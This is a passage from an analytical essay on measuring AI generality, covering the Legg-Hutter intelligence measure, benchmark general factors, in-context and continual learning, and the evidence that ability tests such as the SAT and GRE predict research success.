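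Υ measures performance by adding up rewards and does not count the resources used in training, but it also gives higher scores to agents that learn quickly. The agent does not know at the start which environment it is in, and it can miss rewards while it finds out. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment gives a reward of 2^(−k) at step k if the agent's last two actions were different. The first possible reward comes at step 3, so an agent that alternates from the start receives 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 and so on, for a total of 0.25. An agent that receives nothing until step 10 and then gets every reward totals only about 0.002.

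Legg and Hutter intended this. They thought that solving a difficult problem immediately takes experience rather than intelligence, and that solving it eventually may take hardly any intelligence, because it can be done by trying enough possibilities. They pointed out that standard intelligence tests could rate someone with a great capacity to learn as unintelligent because she had little schooling. They were more interested in dynamic tests, in which the examiner gives feedback after each problem and watches the person adapt. Such tests are expensive to give to people, but a computer could be the examiner when the subject is a machine.

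Their measure therefore fits partly with each side. Like Chollet's, it would rate Deep Blue poorly. Deep Blue can only play chess, so it would score below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards. But the two measures treat prior knowledge differently. If programmers build in the habit of alternating, the agent still gets its 0.25, whereas Chollet would count the habit against it.

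Like Chollet's formula, Υ cannot be computed, but people still use it as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for instance, treats progress in AI as an increase in a system's hypothetical Legg-Hutter score.

### A general factor in language models

Evaluators who can't test everything might hope that scores on a few tests predict scores on the rest. For people, they do to some extent. Scores on different ability tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average. Factor analysis, a statistical method for summarising such correlations, usually yields a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in scores.

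Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in AI. They collected public results for 3,862 models, removed near-duplicates, leaving 591, and compared scores on 12 tests of mathematics, reading, specialised knowledge and common sense. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation.

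The correlations may be higher than in people partly because of the tests. Half of them had 300 questions or more, so luck had little effect on the scores, and none tested spatial ability. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still slightly above the 0.55 to 0.60 found among the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, a standard set of intelligence tests for people.

The result supports the use of snapshot tests, because a model's score on one test is a good predictor of its scores on others. It does not show why the scores are related. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor is intelligence or achievement, and they call it "artificial general ability" to avoid prejudging this. Larger models tended to score higher on it (a correlation of 0.54 with the number of weights and similar adjustable values), with the steepest gains up to about 10 billion. A general factor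 could appear just because some models had learned more of every subject. If one developer trains a model on ten times as much history, law and mathematics as another, its model will probably do better in all three subjects, even if both models learn at the same rate.

The tests were poorly suited to distinguishing the two explanations. Two of the three meant to measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems consisted of mathematics questions, and many of the study's questions were available online. Ilić and Gignac discuss a better test, which the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed in 2011 after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Experts would write a new set of intelligence tests for the computer, and in the harder version its programmers could not add data or algorithms to help it.

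### Ten abilities and a missing memory

Hendrycks and colleagues also borrow from human testing, but they specify in advance which abilities a system needs. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of a century of factor analysis and divides human intelligence into broad abilities. They choose ten of these abilities and give each one 10 points out of 100.

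| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Most of these points reward accumulated skill, but those for long-term memory storage test whether a system keeps what it has recently experienced, such as the plot of a film it saw last weekend or a spreadsheet format its user explained a few days ago. Both models scored zero on storage. One reasoning point, which neither model earned, also depends on learning, because the system must work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its guesses.

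Developers can hide a model's lack of lasting memory by putting a whole collection of documents into its input, which works until the task stretches over days or weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is.

A total score can also hide a gap. A system with 90 points and no memory storage would have what Hendrycks and colleagues call "amnesia", so they recommend publishing all ten scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting all ten equally. With equal weights, a system that scores 90% for speed gets 9 points towards general intelligence even if it can't retain anything new from one session to the next.

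*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same results using geometric means, which multiply scores instead of adding them, so strength in one area cannot make up for failure in another. GPT-5's four working-memory scores, converted to percentages, are 100, 0, 25 and 50. Their ordinary average is 43.8, but the paper gives a geometric mean of 1.9. The zero should make the geometric mean exactly 0, so the paper presumably replaces zeros with a very small number. Penalizing a single failure this heavily seems too harsh as a general rule, because a system with one useless ability can still be valuable. It is more reasonable for memory, which most long projects depend on.

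In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The score of 57 is for a model from 2025, so we can infer little from it about how later models would do.

### Tasks outside the training

The main objection to the performance view is that a high score may be a poor guide to performance on tasks unlike those in training. If developers can buy skill, as Chollet argues, they may have bought it only for the kinds of task the examiner tests.

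Defenders can reply that sufficiently broad training leaves few such tasks. The leading laboratories are making a similar bet with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises many tasks and is rewarded for success. Dhar and colleagues offer some mathematical support, arguing that when a model learns n tasks together, the bound on the gap between its training performance and its general performance shrinks by a factor of about √n. With 100 tasks, the bound would be about ten times tighter.

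That result is weaker than it sounds. Statisticians would normally expect a tenfold improvement from a hundred times as many examples, so the variety of the tasks may not explain the improvement. The guarantee also covers only unseen tasks related to the training tasks, while the objection is about unrelated tasks.

How much the tasks not covered by training matter depends on the work. Suppose that training has prepared a model for 99% of the steps that come up in research, and that unfamiliar steps occur at random. A project of 100 steps then has a 63% chance of containing at least one unfamiliar step (1 − 0.99^100). If failing at one step ruins the project, the model has to learn something new to complete most of its projects. But the familiar steps matter too. A quick learner who knew no chemistry would have to learn nearly every step of a chemistry project, and might take years to reach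 the one that was new to everybody.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording test questions or using similar but distinct ones, which helps to expose a model that has memorised the answers. To see how a model copes with unfamiliar work, an examiner also needs kinds of task that the model's developers did not prepare for. Chollet would set much the same test, but he would also want to know how much practice the model needed.

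## Whether a model with fixed weights can still learn

A language model can often use an unusual filing system correctly a few minutes after a user explains it, although none of the model's weights have changed. If that is learning, a model with fixed weights has some learning ability as well as accumulated skill, and a test may measure both. The arguments so far have assumed that a model stops learning before it is tested.

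### Four kinds of learning

*Continual Learning Exam* gives an update rule in which experience e changes a system's weights θ and stored state s. Four kinds of learning differ in which of these they change.

| Kind of learning | What changes | State afterwards | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training by the developer | The weights | (θ_new, s) | Until later training overwrites it |
| Learning within one session | The input, and the temporary numbers (activations) the network computes from it | (θ, s) | Until the session ends |
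| Learning across sessions through notes | The stored state | (θ, s_new) | As long as the harness keeps the notes |
| Updating weights in use | The weights, and sometimes the notes | (θ_new, s) or (θ_new, s_new) | Until later updates overwrite it |

Because the rule describes only what lasts, it shows no change after a session that leaves no notes, however much the model worked out during that session.

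Notes and weights have opposite weaknesses, according to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*. People can read, correct or delete a note, and adding one doesn't damage the weights. But a growing store becomes harder to search, and a lesson the search no longer finds is effectively forgotten. The search can also return too much. *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, a 2026 essay on groups of AI agents, criticizes Anthropic's Claude for adding irrelevant memories to its answers, such as explaining how a question about fruit flies bears on the user's job hunt. A lesson stored in the weights needs no search and may carry over to new cases, but it is hard to find among billions of numbers and remove.

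Systems also differ in how much of their learning they manage themselves. *Continual Learning Exam* sets out five tiers. At the lowest, fixed rules determine what the system records and when. At the second, the system decides what is worth keeping. At the fourth, it designs its own investigations of a research problem and reuses the findings it has checked. Current products such as OpenAI's Codex are on the lowest tier, with some signs of the second.

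### Inferring a rule from the input

OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper demonstrated in-context learning but did not explain how it works. Over the next three years, researchers studied it in a very simple case, where the model has to infer a hidden linear rule. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on many invented problems. Each problem gave example inputs with their outputs, then a new input whose output the network had to predict. The rule changed every time, so memorising one did not help. The trained networks predicted about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method for fitting a line.

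Suppose the pairs are (1, 3) and (2, 6), and the new input is 4. The hidden rule is to multiply by 3, so the answer is 12. One way to find the multiplier w is to start from zero and correct it repeatedly:

w_new = w + η · Σ (y_i − w·x_i) · x_i

This is gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks. The bracket is the current error on each example, and η sets the size of the correction. With η at 0.1, the first sum is 3·1 + 6·2 = 15, so w becomes 1.5 and the guess for the new input is 6. The second correction raises w to 2.25 and the guess to 9. The third raises the guess to 10.5, and each later correction halves the remaining distance to 12.

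A transformer can carry out these corrections without changing its weights. After the first correction, the guess for a new input x is η · Σ y_i · (x_i · x), a sum of the example outputs, each weighted by the product of its own input and the new one. A transformer's attention layers compute similar weighted sums across the items in the input. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) showed that a simplified attention layer can perform one such correction exactly, so a stack of layers can perform several. The weights hold the procedure for correcting a guess, and the multiplier 3 exists only in the activations. Given the pairs (1, −2) and (2, −4) instead, the same network's guess would move toward −8.

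These studies prove that a transformer can learn this way, and small ones trained on such problems behave much as if they do. It is less clear what large language models do with ordinary text. Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in worked examples with random ones, and accuracy on many classification tasks barely fell. The examples must have helped the models recognise tasks they had already learned in training. Wei and colleagues (2023) then swapped the labels consistently, so that a favourable review was labelled negative, and found that large models tended to follow the new labels while small ones kept to the usual meaning. Large models therefore seem both to recognise tasks they have already learned and to learn from the examples, but exactly how is still unknown.

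### Skill program or learner

In Chollet's terms, the training algorithm looks like the intelligent system, and the released model looks like the skill program it produces. That description fits a model that answers from what it learned in training, but it fits the linear-rule network poorly, because the rule that turns 4 into 12 isn't stored in the network's weights. The network works out the rule from two examples, as an intelligent system does. Chollet's definitions allow the network to be described as either an intelligent system or a skill program, because a skill program can have a working memory.

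The starting point determines what counts as experience. If the examiner starts counting when training begins, the model's experience runs to trillions of words. Starting at the session instead turns all that training into priors and leaves two pairs of numbers as the experience. The model then looks like a very quick learner, but its score under Chollet's formula would be low because it started with most of what it needed. If training had already supplied 95% of a solution, the remaining difficulty could be at most 0.05, and the score for that task would be no higher than about 0.05.

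A snapshot test can include some of this learning, because a single task may require the model to learn. Some questions explain an invented notation and then ask the model to use it, and a programming job that would take a person two days may involve code the model has never seen. The score mixes this learning with accumulated skill, but an examiner can partly separate them by varying how much help the input gives. Suppose one model scores 30% without examples and 70% with eight, while another scores 70% either way. They tie when the test provides eight examples, but only the first model improved by using them. Even then, as Min and colleagues found, the examples may only have reminded it of something it already knew.

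### Why new training erases old skills

The obvious way to make the learning from a session last is to train the model on what happened, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, a problem researchers have known about since 1989. A network with two weights and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows how. Its first task is to output 2 when the input is (1, 1), and it has learned to do so with both weights at 1. The developers then train it only on a second task, which is to output 3 when the input is (1, 0). Training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged because x₂ is zero. The network now gets the second task right but outputs 4 on the first. Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, but nothing in the second round of training penalised errors on the first.

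IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* groups the remedies into three types. Replay mixes old examples with the new ones, which in the small network would lead training to 3 and −1. Regularization slows changes to weights that earlier tasks depend on. The third type adds capacity for the new skill. A popular version, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones alongside them. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for changing a recipe but would not turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

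There is some disagreement about whether larger models forget more or less. Transformer mentions evidence that larger language models may forget more. Andrew Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) that they forget less, because the adjustments for different tasks overlap less in wider networks. The small network above would have lost nothing if its two tasks had used different weights. He also points out that developers train language models in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. This is good evidence that forgetting in large models is far from total. But developers plan those stages and blend the data between them, whereas a model that learned while in use would receive tasks in whatever order its users brought them.

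Networks can also lose the ability to learn after long training, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind the continual backprop algorithm. The published tests of that algorithm used networks far smaller than today's language models.

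### Changing the weights in use

Test-time training turns the material a model is given into practice problems and adjusts the model's weights on them before it answers. If a puzzle comes with three solved examples, the system can hide the answer to one, train the model to predict it from the other two, and then repeat this with each of the others. Discarding the new weights afterwards restores the model's old skills but erases what it just learned. *Continual Learning Exam* therefore counts test-time training towards continual learning only when the system keeps the changes. Google's Titans design, from 2024, is a compromise in which the main model stays frozen while a small, separate memory module changes its own weights whenever the input is surprising.

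Self-distillation is meant to store in a model's weights what the model learned from its input. The same model serves as both teacher and pupil, but only the teacher's input includes the helpful material, such as a user's explanation of how a company numbers its invoices. Training adjusts the pupil until it makes the same predictions as the teacher without seeing the explanation. Because the targets come from the model itself, they should change its weights less than text from another source would. Lampinen considers this an effective way to move skills from the input into the weights, though he doubts that anyone could distil every session.

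A method that Google described in October 2026 combines several of these ideas. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model takes in information during a "wake" phase and holds it in short-term components. In a "sleep" phase, it stops taking input, distils the new information into previously unused parts of the network, and then practises on examples it generates itself. When the researchers taught it one unfamiliar language after another, its performance on the earlier languages hardly dropped, whereas ordinary training caused forgetting. These are Google's own results, and the method has not appeared in a product.

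The model in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) edited its own weights but did not come close to improving steadily. The Rio Times reports that in eight sessions under the main procedure, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five, and one of the three made no significant difference. Every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another.

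Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. By late November this had not happened in the sense that matters most to him and his critics. A 2026 Mint column, *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, describes released models as static and predicts that laboratories will later ship ones that update themselves. Products did carry notes from one session to the next, so the prediction could count as partly correct on a generous reading of "satisfying".

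Technical difficulty is only one reason for the delay. Gabe Goodhart of IBM says that companies trust models with static weights because a system that worked yesterday should work today. A model that learned in use could also behave differently for different customers. It would be harder to test too, as *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out, because many evaluation methods assume a single model that does not change. A snapshot of such a model would start to go out of date as soon as people used it.

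### How much data training takes

Developers who want models to learn from use also have to cope with how much data training requires. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says models need a million times as much data as people to learn the same thing. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), he calculates that a person who takes in 2,000 words an hour reaches about 200 million by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

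Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times 200 million, and a hundred trillion is 500,000 times 200 million. Patel's headline ratio of a million requires 200 trillion tokens, which puts it at the top of his range. But his estimate for people may be too high, which would widen the gap. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College site, calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would hear 105 million by the age of four, and calls even that absurdly generous. The true figure is probably ten or a hundred times smaller.

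The bigger problem is that these ratios compare how much data each learner consumed, while sample efficiency depends on how much each needed to reach the same skill. A model trained on a hundred trillion tokens has learned law, medicine and dozens of programming languages, which no eighteen-year-old has. A model that knew only what the eighteen-year-old knows would not need all that data. Driving is a fairer comparison because both learners end up doing the same job. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, and Patel estimates that self-driving cars have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier life as training. He puts the overall gap at thousands to millions of times, which is easier to defend than a single figure of a million.

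Patel also answers the objection that people learn from sight and sound as well as words. Counting those brings a childhood to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, and at 100 billion the ratio to a hundred trillion falls to 1,000. Patel replies that blind and deaf people take in much less and are just as intelligent. Another objection is that evolution did the training in advance. He replies that the genome takes up only about 3 gigabytes, while a leading model takes up terabytes. The genome is in fact less than one gigabyte, at two bits for each of its three billion letters, which strengthens his point. Its small size rules out a large inherited stock of knowledge, but Patel accepts that a short genome could still specify an excellent way of learning.

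The last objection is that larger models need less data, so models as large as the brain might catch up. Patel tests this with a formula from the "Chinchilla" study of 2022, which predicts a model's error L from its number of weights N and its amount of training data D:

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

An infinitely large model would eliminate the formula's middle term but not its last. With the published exponents (α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the middle term is about 0.82 times as large as the last for a model whose size and data are best balanced for its computing budget. Without the middle term, the last term can be 1.82 times as large for the same error, which reduces the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten. This reduction is small compared with a gap of a factor of thousands, but the formula describes only networks of the current kind, so a better design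 remains possible.

Reinforcement learning is slower still when tasks are long. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* measures in bits how much a model learns. An attempt graded only as pass or fail yields at most one bit, so a model that writes more than 10,000 tokens during the attempt learns less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Pre-training, by contrast, can correct the model at every token.

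### The laboratories' bet

This inefficiency may not matter. In Patel's view, given in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), the laboratories are betting that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of simulated settings will acquire general habits of problem-solving, including learning quickly within a session. Developers would then pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. New employees often take six months to become useful, but a long enough input could hold a record of six months' experience.

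The words might nearly fit in a model's input already. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, 125 eight-hour working days come to two million words, and Transformer reports that several models accept inputs of one to two million tokens. Screenshots and files would take up far more room.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is sympathetic to the bet. In August 2025 he called continual learning "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems". When Patel interviewed him in February 2026, he accepted that models train on far more words than people ever hear, but he thought trained models were very good at learning within a long input. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* summarises his answer as being that the puzzle probably doesn't matter. C. O'Neill similarly replies to Patel that the million-fold gap is real but measures "the wrong loop".

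Patel objects that some work cannot be rehearsed. To improve a model at programming, developers can give a thousand copies the same broken software and reward the ones that fix it. They can't send a thousand copies to try the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would block them, and building a convincing imitation of every website takes a lot of labour. Nobody can rerun an election, a court case or the founding of a company. The result may also take years, and it is hard to tell which decision made the difference. A six-month laboratory experiment presents some of the same difficulties.

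However, people can't rehearse unrepeatable tasks either. Lyndon Johnson won the 1948 Texas Senate race after learning from a few earlier campaigns, and the labs are betting that models will be able to learn in the same way within a session. Patel's argument shows that developers can't train a model directly on such tasks. The labs could still be right if practice on repeatable tasks teaches models to learn well on unrepeatable ones, and Patel agrees that whether it does is an open question.

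His evidence that it will fail is weak. He notes that models had improved slowly at operating computers, even though success is easy to check, but adds that they had seen less visual training data and that video fills up the input quickly. He quotes Amodei saying that a model trained on short inputs may do worse on long ones, but admits that he may be reading too much into the remark.

Patel also complains that even if a model became an expert during a session, it would lose that expertise at the end unless something saved it. He estimates that laboratories use 30 to 50% of their computing power to run models for users, and that the models learn almost nothing from this work, although it reveals their real mistakes. He compares a model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship. Notes can save some of what happens, but Patel thinks lasting expertise has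 to go back into the weights, because the input can't keep growing and because compressing experience helps a learner generalise. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle.

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) object to the whole approach, writing that models learn "essentially nothing" once people start using them. This is too strong if in-context learning counts, but their main complaint is that models don't manage their own learning. A toddler with a new toy can try it out, watch another child or listen to an adult, and switches between these without help. In AI, engineers choose the data, pick the training method and rebuild the model when it stops fitting its surroundings. They argue that more training data won't fix this, because the data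 always misses some rare cases and the world keeps changing. Sutton and Javed argue similarly, in their "big world hypothesis", that the world is so much more complex than any learner or simulator that every approximation of it needs constant updating.

A defender of fixed weights can argue that a model can keep up with a changing world through its input. A model that reads this morning's results does not need them in its weights. This works as long as the model can find what it needs and fit it in its input, which is easier for a changed fact than for a skill that takes months to build.

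Lampinen regards the boundary between learning in the input and learning in the weights as artificial. People also have several kinds of memory, but these overlap, and changes in the brain's connections can last from milliseconds to a lifetime. He thinks AI systems may need something similar before they can build new skills on old ones as efficiently as people do, but he doesn't think any particular achievement requires it. A language model may learn a new field of mathematics less efficiently than a mathematician and still discover something new in it, as some models appear to have done already.

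## How well ability tests predict success in research

Psychologists have followed thousands of people from an ability test into their working lives and found that, on average, high scorers go on to do more research. The size of the effect depends heavily on who took the test and on what counts as success.

### Children who took a college entrance test

Much of the evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) describes more than 5,000 participants in five groups, four of which joined at about 12 or 13. Almost all of these children had to score in the top 3% on an ordinary school achievement test before taking the SAT, a college entrance test meant for students four or five years older.

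The SAT was useful because ordinary school tests are too easy for such children, and their scores bunch together near the maximum. Few of them had studied algebra, so Lubinski and Benbow think the test measured reasoning more in them than in older students who have taken the courses. A score of 500 on the mathematical or verbal half put a child in the top 1 in 200, and 700 in the top 1 in 10,000. At summer schools, children who scored 500 could complete a full high school course in three weeks, and those who scored 700 could cover at least twice as much.

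Twenty years later, 30% of those who had scored 500 or more held a doctorate (a PhD or a degree in medicine or law), as did 50% of those who had scored 700 or more. About 1% of Americans earn a doctorate. Vanderbilt University (2014) reports a slightly lower figure for the top group, 44% at age 38.

The comparison with the general public overstates how well the test predicts success, because children who enter a talent search probably have ambitious families and good schools, and the project itself offered them accelerated courses. It is fairer to compare children who scored in the 500s with those who scored in the 700s, since both groups took part. If we pick one person at random from each group, there is a 35% chance that only the higher scorer has a doctorate and a 15% chance that only the lower scorer does.

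*Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, by Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, compared 380 people from the top group with 586 graduate students from leading American departments of mathematics, engineering and physical science. By their mid-30s, the two groups were about equally successful, for example in getting tenure-track posts at top universities. The departments had chosen adults who already wanted to be scientists, while the talent search had selected people using only a test taken before the age of 13.

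Most high scorers still don't become academics. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, by Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, followed up two of the groups after four decades. The participants had published 7,572 refereed articles and secured 681 patents, but only 4.1% had tenure at a major research university.

### People with the same level of degree

University admissions could explain all this even if ability does not matter in research itself. Universities use test scores to choose students, so high scorers are more likely to get a place on a doctoral programme, and people with doctorates publish more.

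*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) compared people with the same level of education. The study tracked 1,586 people who had scored in the top 1% on the SAT's mathematics section by age 13 and, more than 25 years later, grouped them by whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. In each group, people with higher scores at 13 were more likely to have at least one patent or scientific publication. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) add that the pattern holds after controlling for university quality.

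The sceptic's explanation is therefore incomplete at best. The result is also more impressive because comparing people with the same degree should weaken the link between scores and publications. Someone who earns a doctorate despite a lower score probably has other strengths, such as persistence, that should also help her publish.

The study's measure of success, one patent or publication, is easy to meet and counts a minor paper as much as a famous discovery. People with the same level of degree may also have studied different subjects. If the highest scorers tended to take doctorates in physics and the others in law, some of the difference in publications would be due to the subject. And because everyone in the sample was in the top 1%, the study shows that differences matter even among very able people, but not how well a test works for the usual range of graduate students.

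### The Graduate Record Examinations

The main evidence on how well ability tests predict success in research comes from studies of the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), which American graduate schools use for admissions. The general test covers verbal, quantitative and analytical skills, and separate subject tests cover fields such as biology and psychology. *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations* (Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones, 2001) pooled 6,589 correlations from 1,753 samples, with a total of 82,659 students.

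The table gives two correlations for each test and outcome. The first is the average among students who enrolled, and the second is an estimate of what it would have been among everyone who applied. For grades and faculty ratings, the second figure also allows for imprecision in the grades and ratings.

| Outcome | Verbal | Quantitative | Subject test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate grades | 0.23 → 0.34 | 0.21 → 0.32 | 0.31 → 0.41 |
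| Faculty ratings | 0.23 → 0.42 | 0.25 → 0.47 | 0.30 → 0.50 |
| Completing the degree | 0.14 → 0.18 | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.32 → 0.39 |
| Research output | 0.07 → 0.09 | 0.08 → 0.11 | 0.17 → 0.21 |
| Citations | 0.13 → 0.17 | 0.17 → 0.23 | 0.20 → 0.24 |

The subject tests were the best predictors of every outcome in the table. They measure accumulated skill in a field more directly than the general test does, although a high score may also reflect a strong interest in the subject.

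All the tests predicted grades and faculty ratings better than they predicted research. The figures for research are also the least reliable. Most of the data on research output, and all the data on citations, come from a single 1966 study of applicants for National Science Foundation fellowships. For the verbal and quantitative tests, the correlation with research output varied enough between samples that it might be zero in some settings.

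Kuncel, Wee and colleagues (2010), in *The validity of the graduate record examination*, found that the GRE predicted grades and faculty ratings about equally well for master's and doctoral students, so master's students, many of whom never intend to do research, are unlikely to distort the averages. *Test validity putting it in perspective*, a defence of the GRE by its owner, ETS, also relies on those two outcomes, although neither directly measures research.

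### Studies that found almost nothing

Two studies of biomedical doctoral students measured research output directly. *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* (Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues, 2017) found that, after accounting for other admissions information, general GRE scores did not usefully predict which Vanderbilt University students would graduate, publish more first-author papers or win an individual grant. *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (2017) sorted students at the University of North Carolina into four groups by their number of first-author papers and found that GRE scores did little to predict a student's group.

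For papers, such results are close to what the older figures predict, though many people took them as a refutation of the GRE. *Performance measures of racially underrepresented Ph.D. students in biomedical sciences* gives the size of the Vanderbilt sample as 683. If the true correlation between verbal scores and papers among enrolled students is 0.07, as in the table, a study of that size has slightly less than a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. So the two sides hardly disagree about how well the general test predicts research output. The Vanderbilt study did not examine the subject tests, which had been better predictors.

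In physics, Miller and colleagues (2019) studied doctoral students in 24 programmes and found that GRE scores had almost no power to predict who would finish. In a published critique, the physicist Michael Weissman argued that their analysis was likely to miss a real effect. Departments often admit students with low scores because they have other strengths, and those strengths hide some of the disadvantage that low scores would otherwise predict. He also objected that failing to detect an effect is not evidence that there is none. Even if Miller and colleagues were right, their study measured who finished a degree, not who did good research.

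A newer and more critical meta-analysis, *The Predictive Validity of the GRE Across Graduate Outcomes* (Feldon and colleagues, 2023), combined 1,659 correlations between GRE scores and graduate outcomes from 201 studies. The average correlation was 0.18, and it fell from an estimated 0.22 in 1957 to 0.15 in 2022. Feldon and colleagues recommend that universities stop requiring the test, partly because the requirement may deter Black applicants and others from under-represented groups.

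Two of their statistical arguments are weaker than they seem. They conclude that the GRE had no predictive value in the 62% of cases where the correlation was not significant. But half of the studies had 105 students or fewer, and with 105 students, a true correlation of 0.18 would not be significant about 55% of the time. They also say that their averages are much lower than those of Kuncel and colleagues, but they compare their uncorrected figures with Kuncel's corrected ones. Without the corrections, the general test's correlation with graduate grades was 0.21 to 0.24 in the older analysis and 0.20 in the new one.

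The decline over time is harder to dismiss. Feldon and colleagues suggest the test has become less accurate as graduate students have become more diverse, but the correlations in their data did not vary significantly with the share of students from racial minorities.

### What selection does to a correlation

The corrections in the table are mainly for range restriction, the narrowing of scores that happens when a university admits only high scorers. Suppose eight applicants score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 on a test, and the quality of their later research, in the same order, is 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 8, 5 and 7. The correlation across all eight is 0.83. If a department admits only the top four, their outcomes are 6, 8, 5 and 7, and the correlation among them is zero. The test was still useful for choosing whom to admit, because the four admitted students average 6.5 and the four rejected ones would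 have averaged 2.5.

*Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* (2022) makes this objection to the Vanderbilt study and others like it. One of the others, at four state universities, found that men who dropped out of science and engineering doctorates had higher average quantitative scores (742 out of 800) than men who finished (723). Hardly anyone at those universities had a low score, so the study could not show how low scorers would have done.

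Statisticians can estimate the correlation among all applicants, R, from the correlation r among those admitted:

R = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

U is the spread of the applicants' scores divided by the spread of the admitted students' scores. Kuncel and colleagues found that quantitative scores varied 0.73 times as much among admitted students as among applicants, so U is about 1.37. Correcting for this raises the correlation with research output from 0.08 to only 0.11. At a very selective department, where admitted students' scores vary half as much as applicants' scores, the corrected correlation would be 0.16. To reach 0.3, applicants' scores would have to vary almost four times as much as admitted students' scores.

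Range restriction can therefore explain why a useful test looks useless in a selective department, but correcting for it doesn't make the general GRE a strong predictor of how much people publish. The correction formula assumes a straight-line relationship. If research became nearly impossible below some minimum level of ability, the test could be more useful for screening out very low scorers than the formula suggests. Kuncel and colleagues knew of no evidence for such thresholds, and a large study of job performance they cite found none.

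The best way to avoid the problem is to admit people without looking at their scores. In *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability* (2019), Sealy, Saunders and colleagues studied a Vanderbilt programme that did this for students from under-represented groups. The students' scores ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile, and the study found no link between scores and success. But with only 28 students, the margin of error on the correlation is nearly 0.4 either way, so the true correlation could be 0.3. The staff had presumably also chosen the low scorers for other strengths.

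A test that is too easy has a similar effect. In Vanderbilt University's *Future career of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007), Lubinski explains that the most able students all score near the top when they take the SAT in high school, which makes the differences between them harder to see. So the SAT might predict a scientist's career quite well when taken at 13 but poorly when taken at 17.

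### Choosing between two candidates

Suppose a department has to choose between two random applicants. The one with the higher score will be the better researcher 56% of the time if the test's predictive validity is 0.2, and 60% of the time if it is 0.3. The odds improve when the scores are far apart. If one applicant is two standard deviations ahead, as with scores of 700 and 500 on a test with a standard deviation of 100, the higher scorer will be the better researcher 61% of the time at a validity of 0.2 and 67% at 0.3.

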